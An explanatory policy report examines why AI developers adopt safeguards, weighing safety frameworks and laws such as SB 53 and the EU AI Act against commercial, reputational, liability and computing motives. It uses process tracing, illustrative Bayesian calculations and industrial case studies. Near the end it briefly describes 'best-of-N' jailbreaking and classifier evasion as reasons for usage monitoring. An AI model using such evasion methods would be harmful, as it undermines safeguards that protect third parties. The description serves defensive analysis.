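# Why AI developers add safeguards: separating commercial, reputational and liability motives from safety frameworks and regulation

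## The safeguards in question and the explanations on offer

Companies that build large AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, add safeguards, which are measures to limit the harm that people can do with the models or that the models can cause when they malfunction. For example, a chatbot may refuse to explain how to culture a pathogen, or a company may offer a model that is good at finding software flaws only to security teams it has vetted. Developers usually attribute these safeguards to a published safety policy, and since 2024 lawmakers in the European Union and California have written some of the same expectations into law.

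Safeguards also have ordinary business uses. A bank choosing an AI supplier may prefer the one with tighter controls, and a developer whose model helps a fraudster may face bad press or legal action. A developer may therefore have several reasons for adding a safeguard, but will often mention only one when announcing it.

### The main kinds of safeguard

A misuse classifier is a separate model that reads what a user asks, what the main model answers, or both, and blocks or flags the exchange if it looks dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls content filters of this sort very effective against misuse and accidental harm, but notes that they need extra computing power and that some attacks get past them. The developer pays for that computing on harmless exchanges as well as harmful ones. It also loses some legitimate use, because a filter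 strict enough to stop a poisoner will sometimes stop a toxicologist too.

Access restrictions are rules about who may use a model or one of its capabilities, and they range from identity checks to closed partner programmes. Anthropic describes examples of both in the July 2026 edition of its Transparency Hub. Its cybersecurity safeguards restrict high-risk work such as vulnerability discovery, but security professionals can apply to a Cyber Verification Program for access on select models. Anthropic opened one model, Mythos Preview, to the launch partners of Project Glasswing and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. A developer that restricts access loses revenue from everyone it excludes and has to vet those who apply.

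With usage monitoring, the developer watches how people use a model over time and closes the accounts of those who abuse it. This can in principle catch a user who breaks a harmful job into small steps, each of which looks innocent to a classifier that checks only one exchange at a time. However, Bengio and colleagues warn that some misuse remains hard to detect and that enforcement can get in the way of useful safety research. Monitoring also requires staff, and it usually means keeping and examining what customers type, which a law firm or a hospital has good reason to dislike.

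A developer that delays a release holds back a model it could otherwise sell, either to test it further or to get other safeguards ready. In the meantime, it earns nothing from the model and risks, as Bengio and colleagues put it, losing market share to less cautious competitors.

Developers tend to combine these measures because each has known weaknesses and a second may catch what the first misses. One launch can therefore come with a classifier, a vetting scheme and a delay, and the developer may not have adopted them all for the same reason.

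### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities call for which safeguards. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that September. In May 2024 sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul to publish such policies, and four more joined them later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that twelve had done so by December 2025. All twelve policies include safeguards on deployment, and nine include conditions under which the company would halt a deployment.

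Most of these policies rely on a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which the company promises stronger protection. In the version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework that METR examined, for example, a model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it can give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model at that level until it has sufficiently minimised the risk. At the "Critical" level, which a model could reach by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, for instance, OpenAI requires safeguards even during development.

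In practice, staff generally test the model for the dangerous ability and compare the results with the threshold. If the model has crossed it, they add the safeguards the policy prescribes, then assess how much risk remains and decide whether to release the model. Bengio and colleagues call such promises "if-then commitments".

Words like "meaningful" and "sufficiently" leave much to judgement, however. Microsoft says in its framework that it uses qualitative thresholds because they are flexible, and Bengio and colleagues observe that AI developers, unlike the aviation and nuclear industries, typically set no explicit numerical limit on risk. A company can also act before establishing that a model has crossed a threshold. In 2025 several developers applied heightened safeguards as a precaution, some because they could not rule out that further testing would show a threshold had been crossed.

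This looseness makes safeguards harder to explain. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes companies' risk thresholds as often implicit in the responses they choose, such as restricting access, monitoring more closely or delaying deployment, rather than based on measurable evidence of harm. In those cases, an explanation may become circular, because an outsider infers the threshold from the safeguard and then cites the threshold as the reason for the safeguard.

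### The two laws

California's Senate Bill 53, enacted on 29 September 2025, requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework for catastrophic risks, publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The framework duties apply to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident involving, for example, help with a weapon of mass destruction or a model's escape from control.

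SB 53 does not specify the standards or methods that a framework must contain, but a company must follow the ones it sets out (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). So the law does not order companies to install a classifier or postpone a launch, but it turns a company's own promises into legal duties. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The penalties are modest. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* gives a cap of $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company covered by the framework duties.

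In the bill's opening findings, the legislature acknowledged that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" the use and publication of such frameworks as a best practice. Since those companies had adopted the practice before the law required it, any effect the law has on them must come mainly from making the practice more uniform and harder to abandon.

*Article 55* of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, those "with systemic risk", to evaluate the models, assess and reduce their risks, and report serious incidents. "Systemic risk" means roughly that a model's capabilities or reach could do damage across a whole society. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights among the risks these providers must address.

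The duties are broad, and a code of practice supplies the detail. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the code as voluntary. A provider that signs and adheres to it can show compliance with the Act with less paperwork and more legal certainty than by other means. The safety and security chapter, one of three, applies only to the most advanced models. Under it, signatories commit, among other things, to define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do. These tiers closely resemble the capability thresholds that companies had already adopted. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the code, while xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter.

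The EU backs its rules with a much larger threat than California does. In *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, Stan (2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its global turnover or €15 million.

Frameworks and laws overlap in content, but the companies address them in separate documents. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and other legal requirements, and calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework for the Californian and European rules, and describes its Preparedness Framework as including practices that go beyond current legal requirements. A safeguard that a company adopts under its voluntary policy therefore counts as a different case from one it adopts to satisfy a regulator,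 even if both are the same classifier.

### Seven candidate explanations

Any of the following could account for a given safeguard, and several may hold together.

- The developer's safety framework called for it, because tests showed that the model had crossed a capability threshold or could not show that it had not.
- Regulation required it, or made leaving it out too risky.
- Business customers want assurance that a model is secure and predictable before they build on it, and the safeguard helps to win their trust and their contracts.
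- A scandal would damage the brand among the public, investors and possible recruits, so the developer pays to avoid one.
- Fraudsters, spammers and other abusers cost the developer money directly, and shutting them out reduces the bill.
- The company's lawyers expect that victims of a foreseeable harm would sue, and that a court would ask what precautions the company took.
- Computing capacity is short, and a restricted or late release keeps demand within what the developer can serve.

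The list omits informal government requests. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI limited the first preview of its GPT-5.6 model to "trusted partners" because the US government asked it to. Such a request is close to regulation, but it doesn't come from a safety framework or either of the two laws.

### Why the answer matters

Suppose a developer blocks questions about biological weapons and credits its safety framework. If it would have blocked them anyway to keep its corporate customers, the block is no evidence that the framework works, and a legislator who copies the framework into law because of it is making a mistake. This matters for SB 53, because *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the law's purpose as generating evidence about AI risks for future policy. In its account, companies design their own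 practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check the claims. New York and Illinois have followed with similar frameworks.

The reason for a safeguard also affects how long it lasts and which users it covers. A restriction introduced because a developer was short of chips can disappear when a new data centre opens, even though the model is no less dangerous. A filter added to please business customers may never reach the free version of the product. A voluntary framework doesn't fully protect a safeguard either, because the company that wrote the framework can rewrite it, but outsiders can at least notice and object to changes in a published policy.

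Commercial motives for safeguards are strongest when the harm affects the developer or its customers. Many of the harms that worry governments fall on other people. Economists call such harms externalities, and Bengio and colleagues conclude that companies may therefore have too little incentive to reduce them. Lawsuits could in theory make developers pay for some of this harm. It is uncertain whether existing liability law can do so, partly because harms are hard to trace to a particular design choice and partly because responsibility is spread over developers, application builders and users. If business reasons explained most safeguards, one would expect weak protection against harms to third parties.

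The available evidence does little to settle any of this. Bengio and colleagues find that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that evidence of the measures' long-term effectiveness is limited. Outsiders have rarely assessed whether companies comply with their own frameworks, because most frameworks are recent, public information is scarce and no standard external audit exists. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged it too early to assess the new laws' effects in detail.

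The *International AI Safety Report 2025* update summarises a study of how well companies kept earlier voluntary commitments. Their performance was uneven, best on marking AI-generated content, for example with watermarks, and worst on protecting model weights, the files that would let a thief run the model. Companies may be favouring safeguards the public can see and neglecting the rest. But they also have sound security reasons for saying little about how they guard their weights, and an outside assessor could mistake that silence for neglect.

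Better auditing would help with this problem. An audit can establish whether a company did what it promised, and perhaps whether the safeguard stopped any harm. The deeper problem would remain, because an audit cannot by itself establish that the promise changed what the company did. A company that promises only what it already intended to do would also pass.

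## Setting up the comparison: what exactly is explained, and what each explanation predicts

To find out whether a promise changed what a company did, one has to compare what happened with what would have happened without the promise, which nobody can observe. Historians and political scientists have the same trouble with wars and elections, which cannot be rerun. One of their methods is process tracing. They work out what traces an event should have left under each explanation, such as documents, dates and sequences, and then look for them. This method suits AI safeguards because there are few cases and each leaves some kind of paper trail.

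### Splitting the safeguard into parts

Different causes can explain why a safeguard exists, when it was introduced, what it covers, how strict it is, and whether it lasts.

A safeguard's existence, timing, scope, strictness and persistence can each have a different explanation. In an invented example, a developer adds a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons because its safety framework called for one. It switches the filter on in March instead of June because a hospital chain is about to sign a contract. The filter covers the free chatbot as well as the business product because executives fear a newspaper story. Engineers loosen it after toxicologists complain, and the company still has it two years later because a new law has made it awkward to withdraw.

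Each part also needs a stated alternative. "Why does the filter exist?" might mean "why is there a filter at all?" or "why is it a trained classifier rather than a cheap list of forbidden words?" Customer demand might explain why the developer has a filter, and the framework might explain why it chose the more expensive one.

The same five parts apply to other safeguards with small changes. For a release delay, existence means that the launch happened later than planned, so the analyst needs evidence of the original plan. Strictness is the length of the delay, and coverage is which models and which customers had to wait. The last part becomes whether the company released the model when it had fixed the problem it gave as the reason for the delay, or when something else changed.

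### Choosing the causal question

"The framework caused the filter" can mean at least three things. The framework may have been a but-for cause, meaning that the developer would not have added the filter without it. It may have been one of two or more causes that were each enough to produce the filter, which is called overdetermination. Or it may have been a contributing cause, meaning that it helped bring the filter about, whether or not it was necessary or enough by itself.

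To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose a filter costs $5 million a year, and the company adds it if its executives value the reasons for it together at more than that.

- If keeping to the framework is worth $6 million to them and pleasing customers is worth $1 million, the framework is a but-for cause. Without it, the remaining $1 million would not pay for the filter.
- If each of the two reasons is worth $6 million, the filter is overdetermined. The company would still add it after losing either reason, so neither is a but-for cause.
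- If the framework, the customers and the fear of scandal are worth $3 million each, any two are enough. None of the three is a but-for cause and none would have been enough alone, yet each contributed.

If the company in the last case had no fear of scandal, it would need both remaining reasons to reach $5 million, so both would be but-for causes. Proving that the framework was a but-for cause therefore doesn't prove that customers were irrelevant.

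Which question to ask depends on how the answer will be used. A legislator who wants to copy safety frameworks into law should ask whether they were a but-for cause of the safeguards, since a framework that made no difference at one company may also make none at others when the law requires it. Someone who has to rely on a safeguard for the next five years has more reason to ask whether it is overdetermined, because it would then survive the loss of one of its causes.

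The comparison also has to distinguish motive, which is what people intended, from cause, which is what made the difference. A chief scientist may sincerely want to protect the public and argue hard for a filter that the sales department had already got into the budget, in which case the motive is real but made no difference. A cause can also operate without a motive, as when a shortage of chips holds up a launch that everyone at the company wanted to go ahead. Interviews and memos are good evidence of motive. Evidence of cause has to help show what the company would otherwise have done. It might be an earlier plan or the conduct of a similar company that was not under the same pressure.

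### Writing down the predictions

The next step is to write down what each explanation predicts for each part before looking at the evidence. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera, in *Guide to critical thinking, research, data and theory*, warns that no evidence can count against a theory that fits every possible event. Fear of scandal is the explanation most easily misused in this way, because an analyst can attribute a strict filter to fear of a story about weapons and a loose one to fear of a story about censorship. Committing in advance to a prediction such as "strict on subjects that make headlines, loose elsewhere" prevents the analyst from counting both results as support.

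The table gives predictions for the seven explanations, each on the assumption that it acted alone.

| Explanation | Whether the safeguard exists | When it comes | What it covers | How strict it is | Whether it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | On models at or near a capability threshold | After a test result and before release | The dangers the framework lists, on every product that carries them | Enough to meet the framework's standard, even if users object | Until the company rewrites the framework or new tests lower the risk |
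| Regulation | Where the law applies | Near a legal deadline, or once a law looks likely | The harms and territory the law specifies | The legal minimum plus a margin for error | Until lawmakers repeal the rule or officials stop enforcing it |
| Business customers | Where large buyers want it | Before a sales drive or a big contract | Paid business products, and harms that buyers fear | Up to the point where it starts to annoy buyers | As long as buyers want it |
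| Fear of scandal | Where a failure would make news | After an embarrassing incident at this company or a rival | Vivid harms that reporters can trace to the company | Strict on subjects that make headlines, loose elsewhere | Until public attention moves on |
| Cost of abuse | Where abusers run up bills | After a rise in fraud or spam | Free and cheap accounts, and heavy automated use | Up to the point where more control costs more than it saves | As long as abuse stays expensive |
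| Fear of lawsuits | Where victims could identify themselves and sue | After a lawsuit, a judgment or a lawyer's warning | Foreseeable harms to particular people | About as strict as other companies' precautions | A long time, since withdrawing a precaution looks bad in court |
| Scarce computing | On models that are expensive to run | When demand exceeds capacity | All uses, harmless or not | Limits on numbers of users or requests, with no regard to subject | Until new capacity arrives |

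Some cases may need another row. If a government request explains a restriction, as with the GPT-5.6 preview, the restriction should start soon after officials make contact and end when they are satisfied.

Some columns separate the explanations much better than others. The first does so poorly, because most of the explanations would lead a developer to put a biological-weapons filter on its best model. Coverage is more useful, since a framework that lists biological weapons gives a developer no reason to leave its free chatbot unprotected, while customer demand gives it little reason to protect it. The last column also separates the explanations well, but it takes time, so an analyst writing about a safeguard in the week of its launch can't use it.

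Real cases will often match one row in one column and a different row in the next. This is expected if the parts had different causes, so it doesn't invalidate the table.

### Grading the evidence

Some evidence should change an analyst's mind much more than other evidence. In *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997), Van Evera grades tests by two properties of the prediction they check. A prediction is certain if it must come true whenever the explanation is right, and unique if no rival explanation makes the same prediction. Both properties are matters of degree, and their combinations give four kinds of test.

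A hoop test checks a prediction that must hold if an explanation is true but could also hold if it is false. In Van Evera's example, a murder suspect who was out of the state that day can't have done it, but having been in the state doesn't prove guilt. Similarly, a safety framework can explain why a company introduced a filter only if the framework existed at the time, at least in draft. The idea of such frameworks dates from 2023, so they can't explain a filter that a developer installed in 2021. They could explain one installed in 2025, but the timing alone is weak evidence that they do.

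A smoking-gun test checks a prediction that is unique to one explanation but not certain to hold even if that explanation is true. Catching a suspect with a smoking gun moments after the shot strongly suggests guilt, but a suspect without one may still be guilty. Suppose a leaked plan shows that a company intended to launch a model without a filter, and a second version, dated the day after the model crossed a capability threshold, adds a filter and cites the threshold. That would be hard to account for with the other explanations. Failing to find such a plan would barely weaken the framework explanation, because companies seldom let outsiders see their launch plans.

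Most evidence is weaker. Van Evera calls it a "straw in the wind", meaning that it is neither certain to appear if an explanation is true nor unique to that explanation. A launch announcement that credits the safety framework is an example. A company that had followed its framework would probably write one, and so would a company that had added safeguards to satisfy customers but preferred to talk about safety.

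Doubly decisive tests check predictions that are both certain and unique. Van Evera gives the example of a bank's security camera, whose film proves a suspect guilty or innocent. The closest equivalent for a safeguard would be a full and candid record of the meeting where executives decided to add it, showing what settled the decision. A court might obtain such a record in a lawsuit, but outsiders otherwise lack one.

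Some illustrative probabilities show how lopsided the first two tests are. Suppose a hoop-test trace has a 98 per cent chance of turning up if the explanation is right and a 70 per cent chance if it is wrong. Finding it multiplies the odds on the explanation by 0.98/0.70, or 1.4, while failing to find it multiplies them by 0.02/0.30, or one fifteenth. Now suppose a smoking-gun trace has a 20 per cent chance of turning up if the explanation is right and a 1 per cent chance if it is wrong. Finding it multiplies the odds by 20, while failing to find it lowers them by only about a fifth.

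A failed hoop test counts heavily against an explanation only if that explanation almost certainly requires the evidence. AI companies often act early, and a developer may install a filter months before a law takes effect because its lawyers expect the law to pass. The early date is then only weak evidence against the regulation explanation. Straw-in-the-wind evidence can add up, but only if the pieces are independent. Three pieces that each multiply the odds of an explanation by 1.5 together multiply them by about 3.4. A blog post, a press interview and a conference talk prepared by the same communications team count as roughly one piece.

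### An illustrative calculation

Bayes' rule updates the probability of each explanation using new evidence. It multiplies each explanation's prior (its probability before the evidence) by its likelihood (the probability of seeing that evidence if the explanation is true). It then divides each product by the sum of all the products to give the posterior, which is the explanation's probability after the evidence. The numbers below are invented to show the method and do not describe any real company.

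Suppose a company's filter could be explained by its safety framework alone, by customer demand alone, or by both. An analyst then learns that the company has kept the filter even though it is driving buyers away. Keeping it is a costly signal, an act that would not pay for a firm without the motive being signaled.

If the framework alone was responsible, such friction is quite likely, since nobody designed the filter to please buyers, and the analyst puts the chance at 0.6. If demand alone was responsible, friction should be rare, but a company can misjudge its market, or please banks and lose biotech firms, so the chance is 0.1. If both were responsible, the company would have softened the filter for its customers as far as the framework allowed, so 0.3 seems fair.

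| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework alone | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 55% |
| Customer demand alone | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 9% |
| Both | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 36% |

The products add up to 0.33, so the probability that the framework alone was responsible is 0.18/0.33, or about 55 per cent. The probability of demand alone has fallen from 30 per cent to 9, and that of the mixture only from 40 per cent to 36. The chance that customers played some part, alone or with the framework, was 70 per cent at the start and is still 45.

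More evidence can change which explanation is most probable. Suppose the analyst finds that the company's sales staff had asked for a filter six months earlier, and puts the chance of finding this at 0.1 under the framework alone and 0.5 under either demand alone or both. If the two pieces of evidence are independent given the explanation, the posterior for the framework alone, previously the leading explanation, becomes 19 per cent, compared with 16 for demand alone and 65 for both.

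The "both" row covers several situations. Either reason alone might have been enough (overdetermination), or the company might have needed both. The two reasons might also explain different parts of the safeguard, for example if a filter exists because of customers but is so strict because of the framework. The evidence about lost buyers bears mainly on strictness, so it fits this last possibility well. A single percentage for "both" can't distinguish these cases, so the analyst has to go back to the separate parts of the safeguard.

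The conclusion also depends on the priors. A sceptic might begin with 60 per cent on demand alone, 10 per cent on the framework alone and 30 per cent on both. The same evidence about lost buyers would change those figures to 29, 29 and 43 per cent. The sceptic would have changed their view substantially but would still disagree with the first analyst, which raises the question of where priors should come from.

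### What happened in two older industries

Van Evera advises anyone explaining a single event to check first whether the supposed cause has that effect in general. A rooster crowed before today's sunrise, but crowing does not make the sun rise. AI safeguards are too new to provide much evidence for this check, but other industries have faced the same mixture of law, customers, bad publicity and voluntary promises, and good data exist for two of them.

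*Explaining Corporate Environmental Performance* (Kagan, Gunningham and Thornton, 2003) covers 14 pulp and paper mills in Canada, the United States, Australia and New Zealand. The mills all used the same production technology, so their pollution could be compared. The study compared discharges in 1998 and 1999 and included about 70 interviews, mainly with mill managers but also with regulators, activists and others.

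Nine mills in the United States and Canada released on average 38 per cent of the organic pollution that their permits allowed. *Social License and Environment Protection* (Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton, 2002) attributes part of this gap to caution, since firms build in a margin of safety so that a breakdown will not put them in breach. The regulation row in the table therefore predicts the legal minimum plus a margin, because a safeguard that goes somewhat beyond the law may still be a response to it.

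Regulation accounted for the biggest improvements. Mills bought the most expensive equipment, such as wastewater treatment plants, because rules required it or because managers expected such rules soon. But regulation didn't account for the remaining differences between mills. American regulators punished violations more readily than the other regulators did, yet American mills were no cleaner on average, and mills under the same authority differed as much as mills under different authorities.

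Local pressure explained some of these differences. Kagan and colleagues describe two mills, TS and JF, that operated in the same American state under the same laws. TS stood on a city waterfront, in view of downtown offices, and several environmental groups watched it closely. JF was the main employer in a remote company town. TS discharged 1,271 kilograms of oxygen-depleting pollution a day. JF discharged 4,726, even after the researchers adjusted its figure to discount an older and dirtier process. Another mill spent $13 million on odour control that no law required. Its staff told Gunningham and colleagues that they did it to pacify the community, which was making more than 300 complaints a year.

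The researchers also graded each mill's management, from reluctant compliance to conviction, before analysing the pollution data, so that the results would not influence the grades. The more committed mills polluted less, with a correlation of 0.76 between the grade and the same measure of water pollution. It is hard to know how much of this is due to conviction, because more profitable parent companies tended to have more ambitious managers, and 14 mills are too few to separate the two statistically. The sample may also make the industry look better than it is, because every mill in it had agreed to let researchers in.

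The Canadian mill SH shows how different parts of a single clean-up can have different causes. Scientists found dioxins, a group of toxic chlorine compounds, in nearby shellfish in November 1988, and activists staged dramatic protests. That year the chief executive of the parent company announced that it would rebuild the mill. The provincial government tightened its pollution limits the following May, and in 1991 it ordered mills to eliminate chlorinated discharges by the end of 2002. Meanwhile, Greenpeace organised a boycott of chlorine-bleached paper in Germany, and some of SH's customers began to ask for chlorine-free paper.

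The announcement came before the tighter limits, so the limits could have prompted it only if managers expected them. They may well have, since mills in this study often invested ahead of expected rules. SH then went further than any law required and stopped using chlorine altogether. The resulting paper was cream-coloured and cost more. When buyers would not pay extra for it, SH went back to using some chlorine, though it remained one of the cleanest mills in the study. Protest seems to have started the clean-up, and customers seem to have encouraged its strictest part, which SH dropped when it lost money.

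The second study tests more directly whether a voluntary promise makes a difference. American chemical companies launched the Responsible Care programme in 1989, after a decade of falling public trust and the 1984 Bhopal disaster, in which a leak at a Union Carbide plant in India killed thousands of people. Every member of the main trade association had to adopt the programme's codes, which listed more than 100 management practices. The companies set their own targets and assessed their own progress. The programme did not require outside checks, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

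*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of the programme with non-members. It used the toxic emissions that 3,606 facilities reported to the US government between 1987 and 1996, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business. About 1,500 firms owned these facilities, and between 130 and 160 of those firms were members.

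Larger and better-known firms were more likely to be members, as were firms that polluted more than their peers. Members improved no faster than non-members, and in some statistical models they improved more slowly. King and Lenox are cautious about the slower rate because it was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for fixed differences between firms. They also allow that members may have reported their emissions more fully and so looked dirtier than they were. They are more confident in their finding of no evidence that membership sped up improvement.

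Someone who had looked only at members would have concluded that the programme reduced emissions. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, so members could point to large cuts made under the programme. Only the comparison with non-members showed that these cuts were not evidence that the programme worked.

Jennifer Nash surveyed the environmental codes of American trade associations and found them only in industries that the public or the government distrusted or thought inherently unsafe. This supports reputation as a motive for having a code, but does not show whether the code changes anything. Responsible Care did become stricter. By 2002 the chemical industry had replaced the old codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to an industry reply in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*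 (2002). King later concluded, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and that third parties often check compliance in the more successful ones.

AI safety frameworks resemble Responsible Care in its early years: companies set their own standards, and outsiders rarely check them. But California now penalises large developers for breaking their own frameworks. Each AI company also writes its own framework, so it can't hide among the other members of an association.

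Neither study gives a number to use as a prior. The pulp mill study is a reason to give mixed explanations considerable weight, as the illustrative calculation did with its 0.4. The Responsible Care study is a reason not to assume that a company added safeguards because it has a safety framework. Both studies also relied on pollution data that the law required companies to report, and no equally detailed data exist on the harm that AI safeguards prevent.

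### Two common errors

A common error is to treat motives as exclusive, so that evidence of a commercial reason counts as proof that the safety reason was a pretence, or the other way round. If an analyst removes the "both" row and gives the framework alone and demand alone a prior of 0.5 each, the same evidence about lost buyers puts the framework alone at 86 per cent instead of 55. The increase comes from leaving out the "both" explanation, which would have taken up much of the extra probability and which the history of the pulp mills suggests is often right.

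Testing only whether a safeguard exists does little to separate the explanations, because that is the point on which they most often agree. It is also the easiest point to check, since companies announce their safeguards. In the chemical industry, this test would have meant only counting the firms that signed up to Responsible Care. For a biological-weapons filter, it is more useful to find out whether the free chatbot also has it, how many harmless questions the company is willing to block, and what the company does when a large customer asks for an exemption.

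## Testing for customer demand and the cost of abuse

Safeguards usually help a developer sell its model, because buyers will pay for one that does not embarrass them. A travel agency, for example, loses money if its website's chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agency would pay extra for a model that makes this mistake less often, so even a developer that cared only about profit would have a reason to build one. But when a large customer asks for an exemption, the developer has to choose between the safeguard and the sale.

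### How safety raises the price of a model

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, uses the travel agency to work out how much safety such a market will pay for. In this theory one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms. The model cuts the firms' costs, but it also causes accidents, such as toxic replies or unqualified advice. The firms alone bear the resulting penalties and loss of reputation. The provider suffers nothing directly, and cares about accidents only because they affect what the firms will pay. Events run in this order:

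1. The provider decides how much safety training to give the model.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the fee for access.
3. Each firm decides whether to add safety training of its own.
4. The firms compete for customers.

Everyone looks ahead, so the theory is easiest to solve from the later steps backwards. Suppose accidents would cost a firm L in profit if nobody gave the model any extra safety training, and that raising safety to a level x cuts this loss to L/x^β, where β measures how quickly training pays off. Each unit of training costs the firm λ. The firm wants the smallest total of accident losses and training costs, L/x^β + λx, which it reaches at

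x = (βL/λ)^(1/(1+β)).

In this expression, a firm wants more safety when accidents cost it more, and less when training is expensive. It adds safety only if the provider's model falls short of x, and then only enough to make up the difference.

The provider's training fits each firm's business less well than the firm's own would, so n units of it count as only n^ρ units to a firm, with ρ between 0 and 1. But it helps all m firms at once. If the provider charges a flat subscription, bargaining gives it a share φ of what each firm gains from using the model. It therefore keeps training until its share of the benefit from one more unit, added up over all the firms, equals the cost of that unit, λp. As long as the firms are still doing some training themselves, that point comes where

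m × φ × λ × ρ × n^(ρ−1) = λp.

In an invented example, ten firms would each lose $100,000 to accidents without extra training. β is 1 and training costs each firm $1,000 a unit, so each wants a safety level of √(100,000/1,000), or 10. The provider pays $500 a unit and captures half of the gains, and ρ is one half. Its condition becomes $2,500/√n = $500, so n is 25, which is equivalent to 5 units of each firm's own training. Each firm adds another 5 units for $5,000 and still loses $10,000 to accidents.

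The provider and the firms could reach a level of 10 for less money. The provider now spends $12,000, because one of its 25 units is safety the model had to begin with, and the firms spend $50,000 between them. If the provider trained to 100 units, it would spend $49,500 and the firms would need to spend nothing. The provider refuses because the extra training would cost it $37,500 and bring in only $25,000, half of what the firms save. Tsoy describes this as a collective-action problem in which the firms would gain by jointly paying the provider to do more, but separate bargains over fees don't lead to that.

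Competition between the firms has the opposite effect. A firm with a safer chatbot has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals. Because part of its gain is their loss, each firm invests in more safety than would maximise the industry's total profits. With ten firms whose products are halfway between unrelated and interchangeable, Tsoy's formulas imply that each aims for twice the level that would maximise their joint profits. But each new rival also shrinks the profit a firm has at stake and so lowers its safety target, which means more competition doesn't always lead to more safety. A provider with more customers, however, has more reason to invest.

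A provider that charges by the token (the small unit of text that models process) captures less of the gain and invests less in safety than one that charges a subscription. Anthropic sells Fable 5.1, one of its most capable models, at a base price of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

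No data support the theory, and Tsoy limits it to lower-impact errors, not catastrophic risks. It also assumes that firms are identical and that none can drive the others out of business. The assumption that most limits its ability to explain real safeguards is that more safety never makes an AI model less useful. That may be true of better training data, but it is false for a classifier that turns away a toxicologist and for any safeguard that requires a hospital to hand over its records. The theory is therefore better at showing which harms buyers will pay to prevent than at predicting how much a developer will spend.

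### The externality test

L in the key expression is the firm's own loss. If each accident in the example also cost outsiders three times as much as it cost the firm, the firm would still choose a level of 10. If a court or regulator made it pay for outsiders' losses too, L would rise to $400,000 and the firm would choose a level of 20. If a harm falls entirely on outsiders and the firm doesn't have to pay for it, L is zero and the firm buys no protection.

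If customer demand explains a developer's safeguards, protection should be much weaker against harms to third parties than against equally serious harms to customers. An analyst can test this by listing the harms a safeguard addresses, identifying who would suffer from each, and comparing how much the developer inconveniences its customers to prevent each one.

Customer demand alone is a poor explanation for safeguards that protect people who are not customers and that some customers dislike. Biological weapons are the clearest case, since few of the victims would be customers of the company whose model helped. Bengio and colleagues report that fear of such weapons prompted some of the precautionary safeguards of 2025. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* describes a similar pattern in the launch of Claude Fable 5, Fable 5.1's predecessor. Anthropic's safeguards can block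 questions on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and pass them to an older model, which the company said happened in under 5 per cent of sessions. Some customers found this irritating. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* lists safeguards, along with price and data retention, among the subjects of customer feedback that the new model addresses.

The test has weak points. A bank might not want its name linked to a model that had helped a terrorist, so it would bear a small part of a harm done to others and might pay a little to prevent it. Many cyberattacks harm both customers and third parties, since a thief who uses a company's stolen account to break into another business harms both companies. Weak protection against a third-party harm may also mean only that nobody knows how to build something better. Even a clear result counts only against customer demand as the explanation, because fear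 of scandal, fear of lawsuits, regulation and a safety framework could each lead a developer to protect strangers.

### Fable 5 and the 30-day rule

The externality test works best where a safeguard protects outsiders but visibly disadvantages buyers. Anthropic's release of Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 is such a case. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only approved partners may use, but it has additional safeguards.

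Before then, some business customers had zero data retention, meaning Anthropic kept no copy of their prompts and answers. Anthropic withdrew this option for the new models and would now keep all prompts and answers for 30 days, on its own service and on those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Forrester notes that the rule overrode existing agreements. Customers could keep zero retention on older models. Consumers saw no change, since Anthropic already stored their conversations.

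Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* justifies the rule by citing attacks that are visible only across many requests. In "best-of-N" jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden question in the hope that one gets through. Spying and extortion campaigns can be even harder to spot because the work may be spread over several accounts. Anthropic said that by default none of its staff could read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers could open one through a controlled process, for instance when an automated system had flagged it, and a log recorded each access.

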